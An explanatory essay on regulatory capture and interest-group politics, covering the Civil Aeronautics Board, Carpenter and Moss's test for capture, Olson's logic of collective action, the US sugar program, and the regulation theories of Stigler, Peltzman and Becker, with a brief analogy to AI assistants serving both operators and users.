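# Regulatory capture and the dominance of the best-organized interest

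## What regulatory capture is and how it is recognized

Regulatory capture happens when a public agency with power over an industry comes to serve that industry, or some other organized group, at the public's expense. The usual American example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, a five-member panel that from 1938 decided which airlines could fly between which cities and approved their fares. *Airline Deregulation*, a Heritage Foundation paper, reports that from 1950 into the 1970s, 79 airlines applied for the certificate required to fly the major interstate routes, and the Board granted it to none of them.

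Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), later estimated how much the Board's regulation cost passengers. Its report, *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States*, compared actual fares with those that less regulated airlines would probably have charged, drawing partly on the record of Pacific Southwest Airways, which flew only within California, outside the Board's authority. From 1969 to 1974, actual fares were 22 to 52 percent higher, and passengers would have saved about $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year at the lower fares.

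### One agent, two principals

The Board was an agent, meaning a person, body or system that acts for another party, the principal, and usually knows more about the job than the principal does. Formally, the Board's principal was the public. Its duties under the Federal Aviation Act of 1958 included promoting efficient service at reasonable charges and encouraging competition.

But an agent can also have an unofficial principal. If the airlines in practice directed the Board's decisions, they were also its principal, whatever the statute said. Economists call an arrangement with one agent and several principals common agency. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) surveys models of it, along with models that place the agency below the government and above the firm.

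The public and the airlines were unevenly matched as principals. Passengers had a diffuse interest in cheaper tickets, shared by very many people who each had little to gain. Figures in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency* (Jordan, 1975) imply roughly 166 million boardings a year, which would put the GAO's estimate at about ten dollars a boarding. Hardly anyone would attend a Board hearing over that amount. The airlines had a concentrated interest, shared by few parties who each had a great deal to gain or lose. The same total averages well over $100 million a year for each of the eleven trunk airlines (the large interstate carriers) operating in 1974.

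### The definition

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture as occurring when a regulated industry deliberately turns the rules or their enforcement "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and toward its own. This definition is narrower than common usage, in which "capture" is often a loose synonym for corruption, lobbying or regulatory failure.

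Under this definition, the steering has to be repeated, so one bad decision is not capture. The industry must also have pushed for it, which excludes an agency that drifts toward an industry through muddle or coincidence. "Industry" is shorthand, and Carpenter and Moss accept that a labour union or a group of activists could do the same thing. They also leave the method open, so campaign money, job offers, threats of litigation and years of friendly persuasion could all qualify. The result may appear in a statute or in an agency's rulings.

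The definition also covers regulation that is too weak. Older writers were mostly thinking of cases like the Board, where regulation keeps newcomers out and incumbents welcome it. Carpenter and Moss add what they call corrosive capture, in which firms get rules loosened or left unenforced to save money. American banking offers a plausible example. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind the national banks and savings institutions they supervised. Judge Richard Posner, in a chapter of the same book, suggests that the term "capture" has outlived its usefulness because firms now mostly try to weaken regulation rather than control it. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, agree with him about the change but keep the word. That seems right, if only because an agency that goes easy on an industry at the industry's urging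 has failed the public in much the same way as one that shuts out the industry's competitors.

### Strong and weak capture

Carpenter and Moss think that whether the government should abolish a captured agency depends on how much good its regulation still does. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation at all, or with a wholly new policy and agency. Regulation under weak capture still helps the public, though less than it should. For a long time, many economists thought instead that the government should obviously abolish a captured agency.

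Moss and Carpenter put this as an inequality. Let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its costs, and *C* the further loss that capture causes. Let *η* be the smallest net benefit that makes the policy worth having, which can be zero. Without capture, the regulation is worth having if

*B* − *K* ≥ *η*.

Capture is strong when it reverses the verdict:

*B* − *K* − *C* < *η*.

A hypothetical safety rule has benefits of $100 million and costs of $60 million, with *η* set at zero. If lobbying waters the rule down so that the public loses $25 million, the rule still yields a net benefit of $15 million, and the capture is weak. If the public loses $50 million, the rule does net harm of $10 million, and the capture is strong. The threshold between weak and strong capture is a loss of $40 million, the rule's original net benefit.

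The strength of capture in this sense is different from the amount of influence the industry has. A small concession can be enough for strong capture if it makes a barely worthwhile rule worse than no rule, while a very valuable rule can still be better than nothing after heavy industry influence. Moss and Carpenter nevertheless expect heavy influence and strong capture to go together in practice.

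Weak capture calls for repairing the regulation, while strong capture may justify repealing it. But where the industry has already stripped the rules of most of their force, repeal would remove what is left, and it makes more sense to replace the agency or the law with a stronger one.

Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is quite rare and that most regulation suffers from weak capture at worst. Their evidence is a set of case studies, mostly of American agencies, in which the contributors looked for strong capture and found little credible sign of it. This evidence deserves some weight, but the result is partly due to the standard of proof, which requires evidence of intent. Moss and Carpenter concede that this requirement may lead them to miss real cases.

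### The test, and how the Board does on it

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to supply the following:

- an account of the public interest, stated definitely enough that someone could show it to be wrong;
- evidence that policy moved away from that interest and toward the group's;
- evidence that the group acted, and meant to, in a way that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

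Engstrom (2013) points out that no one can claim policy moved away from the public interest without an account of what that interest is, because the claim depends on what policy would have been otherwise, which is a hard counterfactual question. Critics of an agency can easily skip this account because they tend to think it too obvious to state.

The Civil Aeronautics Board shows how hard. If the public interest in air travel means low fares, then the GAO's figures are good evidence of a departure from it. However, the 1958 Act also told the Board to foster sound economic conditions in the industry and to guard against destructive competition. And the GAO was careful to say that cheaper flights would have been more crowded, and on some routes less frequent. A traveller who cared more about catching the next plane than about the price of the ticket might have preferred things as they were.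 (It is doubtful that most passengers did, given how much they were paying for the privilege.)

The airlines' own role is harder to establish. They had favoured the 1938 Act that created the Board, which is some evidence of their influence, but separate evidence is needed to show that they influenced nearly four decades of later rulings. Donald Baker, a Justice Department official, testified in Senate hearings in 1975 that the people whom agencies were supposed to regulate had generally had a heavy influence on those agencies. His testimony is an experienced observer's view of agencies in general and does not document what any airline did to get a particular ruling.

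Jordan thought that the Board's rules let airlines charge as much as 50 to 100 percent more than they could have without regulation, yet the industry went through long stretches of low profits or losses. His explanation was that the Board controlled fares and entry but had little direct power over the quality of service, so airlines that could not compete on price competed with newer aircraft, more frequent flights and more elaborate service on board. As a result, many seats went empty. In 1973 the trunk airlines filled 52.4 percent of their seats, while the lightly regulated California carriers had averaged about 71 percent over the twelve years Jordan compared. Some of the remaining revenue from higher fares went to the airlines' employees, who could bargain for higher wages without fear of a cheaper rival, and to the aircraft manufacturers, who sold more planes.

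This doesn't really clear the airlines, since a group can win favourable rules and then squander the proceeds. But it does make profits a poor test of capture, and it complicates the question of who captured the Board. By the time of the GAO's report, the Board itself had concluded that this form of regulation no longer served the public interest and that Congress should legislate for more competition, which would be an unusual position for a captured agency.

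Carpenter and Moss think the Board is probably the American case closest to meeting their standard, but even here they find proof of the industry's role elusive. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their book, Wallach calls the definition exceptionally demanding and notes that some of the book's contributors do not keep to it. One contributor finds capture at the Department of Transportation because business was heavily involved in its rulemaking and consistently got results, but does not say what the public interest required, so business might simply have had the better arguments.

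Wallach also gives the best reason to keep the test strict, even though almost nothing passes it. Calling an agency captured lets a critic skip the argument over whether its policy is any good and dismiss anyone who defends the policy as another tool of the industry. The test probably works best for grading evidence, which is more informative than a yes or a no. In the Board's case, the evidence of a departure from the public interest is strong, but the evidence that the industry had a part in it is weak.

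### Pleasing the industry is not proof

In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission, newly in charge of the American airwaves, decided not to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters. A wider band would have made room for more stations, and existing stations stood to gain from keeping competitors out. The decision suited them, and it became a textbook example of capture.

Moss and Lackow (2008), in *Rethinking the Role of History in Law &amp; Economics*, searched the record for evidence both for and against this story. They found that every major interest group had publicly opposed a wider band, and that only the broadcasters disagreed among themselves. In Wallach's account of the later version of the study, engineers feared interference, manufacturers worried that existing sets would become obsolete, and amateur operators did not want to give up more of the spectrum to commercial stations.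 Some of the strongest support for expansion came from broadcasters. A commission with no thought of pleasing the incumbents could easily have made the same decision.

Showing that someone benefits from a regulation is not enough to show capture, because nearly every regulation benefits somebody. If any beneficiary counted as evidence of capture, the theory could never be proven wrong. *Capturing History* (Moss and Decker, 2014) describes a circular argument in which scholars use the theory to infer what an agency must have intended, then cite that inferred intention as historical support for the theory. A correlation between an industry's wishes and an agency's decisions is also insufficient, because it could have other causes. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter, 2014) lists several, including ordinary political representation and the possibility that the industry and the public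 want the same thing on some questions.

### Where the idea came from

People worried about regulatory capture long before the term existed. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who would soon become attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first national regulator of railroads. Olney wrote that the Commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision, that its supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that it would increasingly take the railroads' view as it got older. Carpenter and Moss note that the letter proves only that one interested party predicted capture, although people have quoted it ever since as proof that the Commission was captured.

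Political scientists turned the prediction into a theory in the 1950s. Samuel Huntington argued in 1952 that the Commission had come to depend on the railroads for political support and had grown weak as a regulator. Marver Bernstein generalized the argument in 1955, proposing that regulatory commissions go through a life cycle in which they start as crusaders and end up protecting the industry. Both drew on Olney's letter, and both described agencies that began with a public purpose and lost it. Gabriel Kolko, a historian on the left, went further in 1963, arguing that big business had itself wanted much of the federal regulation of the early twentieth century, so there was less of a public purpose to lose. In 1971 George Stigler, an economist on the right, described regulation as something an industry acquires for its own benefit.

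### The same question for AI assistants

An AI assistant is also an agent that several parties might direct. The developer trains the underlying model, the operator is a business that builds a product on it and sets its standing instructions, and the user talks to the product or relies on it. Suppose a passenger asks an airline's website assistant about getting her money back for a cancelled flight. She wants a refund, but the airline would prefer to give her a voucher, and it wrote the assistant's instructions. She has a couple of hundred dollars at stake, once, while the airline has a stake in every such conversation. The parallel with a regulator is imperfect, because an operator is an open and legitimate principal with every right to limit what its product does. An assistant is not captured merely because it follows the airline's instructions. To show capture, a critic would have to establish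 the same things as for a regulator, namely what the assistant owes the passenger, that it repeatedly departs from this, and that the airline or the developer did something to bring that about.

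## Why small groups with large stakes organize and the public does not

The economist Mancur Olson (2008) argues in *collective action*, a dictionary entry that condenses his 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action*, that large groups usually will not act together to further a common interest, even when every member would gain. Economists had long assumed that they would. By Olson's argument, airline passengers could not be expected to get their way in a democracy just because they vastly outnumbered airlines.

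### Olson's argument

Suppose all the farmers who grow a certain crop want a tariff on imports of it. The tariff would raise the price every grower receives, including those who never paid dues to the organization that lobbied for it, and one farmer's dues are very unlikely to decide whether the tariff passes. A farmer who cares only about his own income therefore keeps his money and hopes the others will pay, which economists call free riding. The others reason the same way, and the organization runs short of funds.

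The size of the group matters because it determines how much of the benefit goes to the person who pays for it. Suppose a group has *n* identical members, and one of them is considering a further contribution that would cost him *c* and raise the group's total benefit by *b*. He receives only *b*/*n* of that benefit, so he contributes only if

*b*/*n* > *c*.

The group as a whole gains from a contribution whenever *b* > *c*, but no member gains from making one if *b* is smaller than *n* times *c*.

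If $1,000 of lobbying brings an industry $5,000 in expected benefits, shared equally, each firm in a two-firm industry gets $2,500. Either firm therefore has reason to pay the full $1,000 itself. In a ten-firm industry, a firm that paid the full amount would get back only $500, and in a group of a million, a member that did so would get back half a cent. Two firms can also bargain with each other, because each notices what the other does. In a group of a million, nobody would notice if one member stopped paying, so no member can use its contribution to bargain.

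When members benefit unequally, each member's share of the benefit, *s*, replaces 1/*n*, and the condition becomes *sb* > *c*. A firm that receives 40 percent of an industry's gains may find it worthwhile to lobby alone, and the smaller firms then benefit without contributing. Olson calls this the "exploitation of the great by the small".

Olson's book divides groups into three types. In a privileged group, at least one member gains enough to make providing some of the benefit alone worthwhile. In an intermediate group, nobody gains that much, but each contribution is large enough for the others to notice, so the members may be able to strike a deal. In a latent group, no single contribution makes a noticeable difference, and nobody contributes without some further inducement. The sociologists Oliver and Marwell note in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* that Olson saw that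 this came close to making the failure of large groups true by definition. He restated it as an empirical claim that what large groups want usually costs more than any one member's small share of it is worth.

Groups can also induce people to contribute through what Olson calls selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person has contributed. Some unions make membership a condition of employment. Medical and legal associations offer their members referrals, insurance and professional publications. American farm organizations get most of their members by deducting dues from the rebates that farmers receive from affiliated cooperatives and insurance companies. These farmers join for the cooperative's services, and the lobbying is a by-product of an organization that exists for another purpose.

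Consumers and the unemployed have nothing comparable. The unemployed can't make membership in a group a condition of employment, and people trying to enter a closed profession are in much the same position. Olson concludes that collective action tends to favour people who are already well established. Even they usually need capable leaders and a lot of time to organize.

### The American sugar program

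The US sugar program keeps the domestic price of sugar high, mainly by limiting imports. The US Department of Agriculture also limits how much domestic processors can sell and lends them money with their sugar as collateral. If the price falls too low, they can hand over the sugar instead of repaying the loan, so the loan rate acts as a price floor.

The latest official estimate of who gains and loses comes from GAO's *Sugar Program* (2023), which drew on earlier economic studies. Sugar users, including food manufacturers, lose $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion a year. Producers gain $1.4 billion to $2.7 billion. Spread over about 14,000 sugar farms, the gain averages roughly $100,000 to $190,000 a farm, assuming that processors pass all of their gains on to farmers. The loss to final consumers averages $3 to $10 a person. (This excludes whatever part of the cost food manufacturers absorb.)

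The American Sugar Alliance, which represents the growers, objects that GAO relied on old and discredited studies. The three studies behind these totals span 2000 to 2020. But GAO found that the gap between American and world refined sugar prices had widened since 2000, even after adjusting for inflation, so the age of the studies is little reason to think the estimates are too high. The stakes are also so uneven that the figures could be badly wrong without affecting the argument. Even using the low estimate for farms and the high estimate for consumers, the average farm has ten thousand times as much at stake as the average person.

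To justify donating $5 to abolish the program, a consumer who counts one year's savings would need to believe that the donation raised the chance of abolition by at least 50 percentage points. A farm with $100,000 at stake could justify giving $1,000 to defend the program if the money raised the program's chance of survival by one percentage point.

But 14,000 growers are still a large group. An average grower's $1,000 would probably not move the odds by a percentage point either, so by Olson's reasoning he should free ride too. The difference between $10 and $100,000 does not by itself explain why the growers are organized.

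Part of the answer is that some growers are much larger than average. The largest 1 percent of farms planted a quarter of the acreage in 2022. If gains are proportional to acreage, each of these roughly 140 farms gains about $2.5 million to $4.8 million a year. Gains were at least as concentrated in the past. GAO's *Sugar Program* (1993) estimated that 1 percent of sugar farms received 42 percent of the growers' benefits in 1991. A few farms of this size could pay for a lot of lobbying and still come out ahead, even if the other growers contributed nothing.

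The growers also had a nonpolitical reason to cooperate. Cane and beets spoil unless they are processed quickly, so farmers need reliable access to a factory. Only 13 processors received sales allocations in fiscal 2022, few enough to bargain with one another in a way that 14,000 farms cannot. At least 11 of them were cooperatives or belonged to families or companies that also owned sugar farms. This arrangement looks much like Olson's by-product organization, although GAO did not examine how the industry pays for its lobbying.

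The program has since become more generous. In 2025 Congress raised the loan rate from 19.75 to 24 cents a pound for raw cane sugar and from 25.4 to 32.77 cents for refined beet sugar, according to The Fence Post's *Sugar industry wins higher support prices, but faces other problems*. USDA (2025) called this the first meaningful increase in 40 years. USDA says the program now runs through 2031. GAO's estimates predate these changes.

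### When a larger group has the advantage

Oliver and Marwell think Olson was wrong about group size. Larger student bodies had more demonstrations in the 1960s, and very large constituencies such as women and black Americans have produced much bigger movements than small ones. Their explanation depends on whether a benefit costs more to provide when more people share it. A tax loophole may take the same amount of lobbying whether it helps one company or a thousand. Someone who would gain enough to pay for that lobbying has no reason to care how many others would also benefit.

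When the cost is fixed in this way, a larger group is more likely to contain somebody willing to pay it. Oliver and Marwell imagine computer centres that can join an international network if one user pays the whole fee, where one user in a hundred has both the money and the desire to do so. The chance that a centre with *n* users has at least one such person is

1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>.

This is about 10 percent for a centre with 10 users, about 63 percent for one with 100, and nearly 100 percent for one with 1,000.

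A larger group may need fewer contributors. In another example, users are pooling money for a $125 software package and are willing to give $5 on average. If everyone would give $5, it takes 25 people. If a few would give much more than the rest, it takes about 15 people in a group of 100 but only 7 in a group of 10,000, because the larger group has more big givers. Oliver and Marwell call these big givers the critical mass. They still have to find one another, which is easier for wealthy people who already know each other than for strangers scattered across a city.

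This is a good objection to the claim that large groups cannot act, but it barely applies to sugar consumers. Oliver and Marwell make an exception for cases where the cost is so high that nobody in the group is willing or able to pay it, which they call extreme but common. Hardly any household eats enough sugar to make financing a campaign against the program worthwhile, and adding more households would not change that.

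The sugar users with large stakes are food manufacturers. Sugar makes up as much as 9 to 10 percent of material costs for confectionery and chocolate, and the manufacturers have their own lobby, the Sweetener Users Association. They could in principle be the critical mass that organizes on consumers' behalf. But manufacturers told GAO that they pass most of the extra cost on to their customers, and the more they pass on, the less reason they have to fight the program. The growers' lobby maintains that manufacturers would keep the savings from cheaper sugar. If so, a well-organized industry bears more of the program's cost than the usual account suggests.

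### Why the cost of lobbying matters

Esteban and Ray, in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, put the question into a formal model in which groups compete for a decision. A group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort that all the groups put in. If a group of *N* people wins, each member receives

*w* = *λP* + (1 − *λ*)*M*/*N*.

Here *P* is a benefit that every member enjoys in full, no matter how many members there are, such as a tariff that raises the price of a crop. *M* is a benefit the members have to divide, such as a fixed sum of money. The weight *λ* runs from 0, when the members divide the whole prize, to 1, when they divide none of it.

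Each member weighs this prize against the cost of effort, and each additional unit of effort may cost more than the last. A tenth hour of campaigning in a week is harder to spare than the first. Esteban and Ray measure this with *α*, the percentage by which the cost of one more unit rises when effort rises by 1 percent. So *α* is 0 when every unit costs the same and 1 when the total cost rises with the square of effort.

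Suppose that a group of 10 and a group of 1,000 compete for the same sum of money, which the winners will split equally. Each member of the larger group has a hundredth as much to gain. If the burden of effort is quadratic, so that the burden of one more hour is proportional to the hours already given, each of them gives a hundredth as much effort. Because there are a hundred times as many of them, the two groups give the same total effort. If the burden rises more steeply, members of the small group find another hour too burdensome sooner, so their larger stakes lead to less extra effort and the larger group gives more in total.

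The larger group's chance of winning this contest depends heavily on how quickly the burden of effort grows. In the model, that chance is about 1 percent if the burden grows in proportion to effort, 50 percent if it grows with the square of effort, and 82 percent if it grows with the cube.

This example has the prize least favourable to large groups, since the members divide all of it. More generally, Esteban and Ray show that the larger of two groups does at least as well whenever

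*θ* ≥ 1 − *α*,

where *θ* is the fraction of a member's prize that does not shrink with numbers, measured in the smaller group. If *α* is one half, it is enough for half of the prize to be of this kind. If *α* is 1 or more, any prize will do. Winning more often doesn't necessarily leave people better off, however. When the members divide the whole prize, those in the larger group can still expect less each.

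The model assumes that the first bit of effort is almost no burden, which is doubtful for most consumers. Under that assumption, everyone contributes at least a little, and millions of tiny contributions can add up. But before contributing anything, a consumer has to learn that a sugar program exists, form a view of it and find out whom to write to, which could easily take more than $10 worth of her time. If so, she and the millions of people like her contribute nothing.

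Esteban and Ray also expect their result to apply less to fights over tariffs, because wealthy groups tend to lobby with money, and the burden of giving an extra dollar rises more slowly than the burden of giving an extra hour. They think it applies better to groups with little money, whose members must give their time.

### When Olson's conclusion holds

Having more members is itself a handicap for a group when they must divide a fixed benefit and the cost of lobbying rises slowly as they do more of it. Sugar growers are in roughly this position because the USDA caps total sales, so more farms would mean less for each.

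Cheaper sugar would be worth the same to a household however many other households bought it. In Olson's formula, the total benefit *b* grows in proportion to the number of households *n*, so each household's share, *b*/*n*, stays the same, at no more than about $10 a year. Consumers have trouble organizing because this is less than the cost of taking part. Fifty people with $10 each at stake would be no more likely to hire a lobbyist.

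A large group will probably stay unorganized if its members' stakes are below the cost of taking part, no member has a stake big enough to justify acting alone, and no existing organization can collect money from them for other reasons. Most of the public is in this position on most regulatory questions. Even groups that do organize usually do less than would be best for them, because each contributor considers only his own benefit. The shortfall tends to grow with the size of the group, even when the larger group achieves more in total.

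An unorganized public can still win. Congress began to dismantle the Civil Aeronautics Board's controls in 1978, though probably few passengers belonged to any group that lobbied for it. Officials may have their own reasons for serving an unorganized public, and a funded advocate can sometimes speak for it. Olson's argument explains which groups press their claims on officials, and George Stigler built on it in his theory of what officials give those groups in return.

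## How officials trade rules for political support

Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) treats regulation as something that politicians sell and industries buy. His central claim is that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He asks what an organized group seeks, what it gives in return, and why a politician who needs votes would agree to a policy that leaves most voters worse off.

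### What industries ask for

The state can lawfully force people to hand over money or stop trading, which no private firm can do. Stigler lists four ways an industry can profit from this power.

The simplest is a subsidy. By 1968 American airlines had received $1.5 billion in airmail subsidies, whether or not they carried any mail.

An industry can also ask the state to keep newcomers out. The number of federally licensed trucking companies fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in 1959, although the freight they carried was growing enormously. Truckers were still filing more than 5,000 applications a year for new certificates when Stigler wrote, so the decline was not due to a lack of interest.

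Industries also seek rules about substitutes, the products that compete with their own, and complements, the products that people use alongside their own. Butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread. Airlines support federal spending on airports.

Finally, the state can fix prices. Even an industry that has shut out newcomers will struggle to stop its members from undercutting one another unless someone with legal power enforces the price. Banks, for example, benefited from a federal ban on paying interest on checking accounts.

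Stigler thinks that an industry with enough political power will usually ask for control of entry rather than cash. He uses the example of oil, where federal import quotas from 1959 cost Americans $5 billion or more a year in higher prices. He estimated that refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. The official reason for the quotas was national defence, but a tariff would have protected domestic supply more cheaply, because the Treasury would have kept the profits from restricting imports.

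Stigler's explanation is that the existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new firm that entered the business to collect it. If 100 refiners split $2.5 billion equally, each gets $25 million, but if 50 more firms join them, each gets less than $17 million. An industry should therefore prefer cash only when newcomers cannot easily enter. Stigler thought that domestic oil producers, who owned a scarce resource, would have been equally happy with a tariff or a cash payment. He offers the argument as an illustration and gives no figures on entry into refining.

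The quotas also show that an industry does not get its favours in the most profitable form. The smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, and the largest received 3.8 percent. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so the government gave them more than an efficient cartel would have.

### What industries pay

A political party needs votes and resources, and in Stigler's account industries supply both in exchange for favorable rules. They contribute to campaigns, raise funds, employ party workers and run expensive programs to rally supporters and quiet opponents. They may also pay politicians personally. Stigler guesses that so many legislators are lawyers because any company can send business to a legislator's law firm, whereas it would have to bribe a legislator who was a physician.

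He accepts that the oil quotas would have lost a direct vote among informed citizens. But citizens instead vote every few years for a representative who takes positions on hundreds of questions, most of which they have no reason to study. If a representative refuses favours to ten large industries, all ten will work to replace him, while most of the people whose money he saved won't notice. The representative also can't build a majority from everyone who opposes some favour, because those who resent the oil quotas may support their own farm subsidies or the local navy shipyard.

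Competition between parties puts some limit on what the party in power can demand in return for favorable rules. If it demands too much, the groups seeking those rules can help elect another party.

Stigler concluded that it was pointless to criticize the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring railroads, and compared this to criticizing a grocery chain for selling groceries. He argued that reformers would have to change the Commission's political support and stop rewarding commissioners for serving the carriers.

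### Truck weights

Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that states had set for trucks by 1932–33. Trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads, so he expected stricter limits where rail hauls were short. He expected looser limits where many farmers owned trucks and where the roads could bear the weight. His regressions estimate how the limit, in thousands of pounds, varied with each of these factors.

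| | Four-wheel trucks | Six-wheel trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 48 | 46 |
| Trucks on farms per 1,000 farm workers | 0.0336 (*t* = 3.99) | 0.0437 (*t* = 2.01) |
| Average length of rail haul, in miles | 0.0287 (*t* = 2.77) | 0.0788 (*t* = 2.97) |
| Percentage of highways with a high-quality surface | 0.2641 (*t* above 3) | 0.2528 (*t* = 1.15) |
| Constant | 12.28 | 10.34 |
| *R*² | 0.502 | 0.243 |

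The *t*-value compares an estimate with its margin of error, and by convention a value of about 2 or more means chance is an unlikely explanation. *R*² is the share of the variation among states that the equation explains. An extra 100 miles of average rail haul goes with a weight limit about 2,900 pounds higher for four-wheel trucks and 7,900 pounds higher for six-wheel trucks.

Stigler calls all three explanatory variables statistically significant. They are in the four-wheel equation, but in the six-wheel equation road quality has a *t*-value of only 1.15. The six-wheel equation also leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained.

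A more serious problem is that a legislature with no interest in helping railroads might have produced the same pattern. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, report this objection from Daniel Carpenter. In thinly populated states, railroads have to carry goods farther and heavy trucks endanger fewer people, so legislatures could reasonably allow heavier trucks for the sake of residents. Stigler's equations cannot separate the two explanations because they leave out population density.

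His best evidence, which is outside the regressions, is that Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, where it competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. It is hard to see how safety or road damage could explain the difference, since stopping at a second station doesn't make a truck harder on the road. Some evidence also suggests that the railroads pushed for such rules. The Cato Institute traces state regulation of trucks and buses between 1914 and 1931 chiefly to railroad pressure and to court decisions in suits that railroads brought. California began regulating these carriers only after the railroads sued its regulatory commission.

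### Occupational licences

Licensing keeps unlicensed competitors out of an occupation, so Stigler expected states to license an occupation sooner where it was politically stronger. He measured political strength by the occupation's share of the labour force, because members have votes, and by the fraction of its members in large cities, where they are easier to organize. He ran separate regressions for eleven occupations, including lawyers and embalmers.

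Nine of the 22 coefficients are statistically significant by his count, and all nine have the sign he expected. Two of these have *t*-values of only 1.94 and 1.70, so a stricter threshold would leave seven. *R*² ranges from 0.007 for embalmers to 0.329 for veterinarians. When he pooled the occupations, urban concentration clearly mattered (*t* = 4.00) but size did not (*t* = 0.59), which fits poorly with a theory in which occupations win favorable rules partly by offering votes.

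Stigler admits that the results are not robust and partly blames crude data. For example, he had to use the 1930 census to measure the strength of barbers, although 14 states were already licensing them by 1910. He also compared professions in 1960 and found that incomes averaged $8,741 in the licensed ones and $5,768 in the unlicensed ones. He assumes that the licensed professions already earned more before licensing. If they didn't, the comparison may only show that licences raise incomes.

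The urban result also has an explanation that doesn't involve lobbying by practitioners. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that licensing may protect customers who cannot judge quality for themselves. If so, it would do the most good where many people buy and sell the service, and states would have had reason to act sooner in those places.

### Why the industry gets less than it wants

On Stigler's account, one group wins the auction for a regulation and everyone else pays. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, argues that an official who wants as much support as possible would not sell everything to one bidder. He writes support as

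*M*(*p*, *π*),

where *p* is the regulated price and *π* is the industry's profit. Support rises with profit, because a richer industry gives more, and falls with price, because consumers resent paying more. The official raises the price until the support he gains from another dollar of profit just equals the support he loses by raising the price enough to create it.

A simple version of the model shows what this does to prices. Suppose that consumers buy *q* = 30 − *p* units and that each unit costs $10 to make. The industry's profit is then (*p* − 10)(30 − *p*). Consumers' gain, meaning the most they would have paid for what they buy minus what they do pay, is (30 − *p*)²/2. If a dollar of consumer loss counts *w* as much with the official as a dollar of profit, he maximizes

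(*p* − 10)(30 − *p*) + *w*(30 − *p*)²/2,

and the best price for him is

*p* = (40 − 30*w*)/(2 − *w*).

An official who ignores consumers (*w* = 0) sets the price at $20, as a monopolist would. If he cares about consumers half as much as profit (*w* = 0.5), the price is about $16.70. If he weighs the two equally (*w* = 1), it falls to $10, which just covers the cost.

Consumers can win a lower price even with little influence. Cutting the price from $20 to $19 costs the industry only $1 in profit, because extra sales offset most of the loss from the lower price, and consumers gain $10.50. An official would make this cut even if he cared about consumers only a tenth as much as about the industry. Peltzman concludes that a government-run cartel will always earn its members less than a perfectly organized private one, provided that higher prices lose the official at least some support.

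He applies the same reasoning within groups. An official can win more support by favouring some consumers over others, and some consumers may even gain from a subsidized price. Stigler had noted that outsiders often get a say in an industry's regulation, which makes sense if officials seek support from several groups at once.

Any price from $10 to $20 fits the example for some value of *w*, and nobody can observe *w*. Peltzman therefore looks at how regulated prices should respond to changes in cost and demand. In the example with *w* = 0.5, a $3 rise in unit cost raises the regulated price by $2, while a monopolist would raise it by only $1.50. If consumers want three more units at every price, the regulated price rises by $1, while a monopolist would again raise it by $1.50. Consumers thus bear some of the burden when the industry's costs rise and share in the gain when demand grows. Peltzman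 expects regulation to favour producers more in depressions and consumers more in booms.

The model also implies that officials should prefer to regulate monopolies or highly competitive industries and leave those in between alone, because officials gain most where the existing price is far from the one they would choose. This fits the regulation of railroads and telephones on the one hand and of trucking, taxis and barbers on the other. But Peltzman concedes that the model doesn't explain why the government was so slow to regulate many competitive retail and manufacturing industries.

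Peltzman ran a sharper test using air fares. Long flights cost less per mile than short ones, and an official seeking wide support would spread some of this saving among all passengers, so fares should rise steadily relative to cost as distance increases. A monopolist's fares would also rise relative to cost, but only up to about 600 miles, because few business travellers would consider road or rail for longer trips. Using 1968 cost estimates for 29 city pairs, Peltzman found that the ratio of fare to cost rose as steeply above 600 miles as below. Doubling the distance raised the ratio by about 12 percent.

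By 1974 this pattern had disappeared. The Civil Aeronautics Board had let fares on the shortest flights more than double while those on the longest rose by less than 30 percent, which brought prices into line with costs. Peltzman wrote that he would not pretend his model offered any insight into the change.

### Waste and the losers' opposition

Peltzman (1989), in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, counts a 1983 article by the economist Gary Becker as the theory's other major development. Becker models politics as a contest in which groups that receive subsidies and groups that pay for them both apply pressure. The payers lose more than the recipients gain, because taxes and artificially high prices discourage transactions that would have benefited both sides. This difference is the deadweight cost, and Becker argues that a higher deadweight cost encourages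 the payers to fight and discourages the recipients.

In the pricing example, raising the price from $10 to about $16.70 gives the industry $89 and costs consumers $111. Raising it the rest of the way to $20 gives the industry only another $11 and costs consumers another $39. This last part of the increase is by far the most wasteful, so consumers have the most reason to oppose it and the industry has the least reason to press for it.

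Becker's argument also allows for regulation that does some good. If a rule corrects a market failure, its supporters gain more than its opponents lose, so other things being equal they should be able to apply more pressure. But other things are often not equal, and consumers who would each save only a few dollars by ending a policy may do nothing, however wasteful it is.

### Deregulation as a test

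In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the federal government removed many of the controls that Stigler had used as examples. Joskow, Noll and colleagues (1994) explain in *Economic Regulation* that if interest groups were behind this, regulation must have stopped benefiting some of the organized groups that had supported it, perhaps because changes in technology or demand had left less profit to share. Those groups should then have turned against it.

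According to *Planes, Trains, and . . . Trucks*, this is roughly what happened with railroads and air cargo, where the affected industries wanted deregulation. Passenger airlines and trucking were different, as Joskow and colleagues report that both industries opposed deregulation, along with organized labour. Economists had thought neither industry was likely to be deregulated, because well-organized groups had so much money at stake in keeping the rules.

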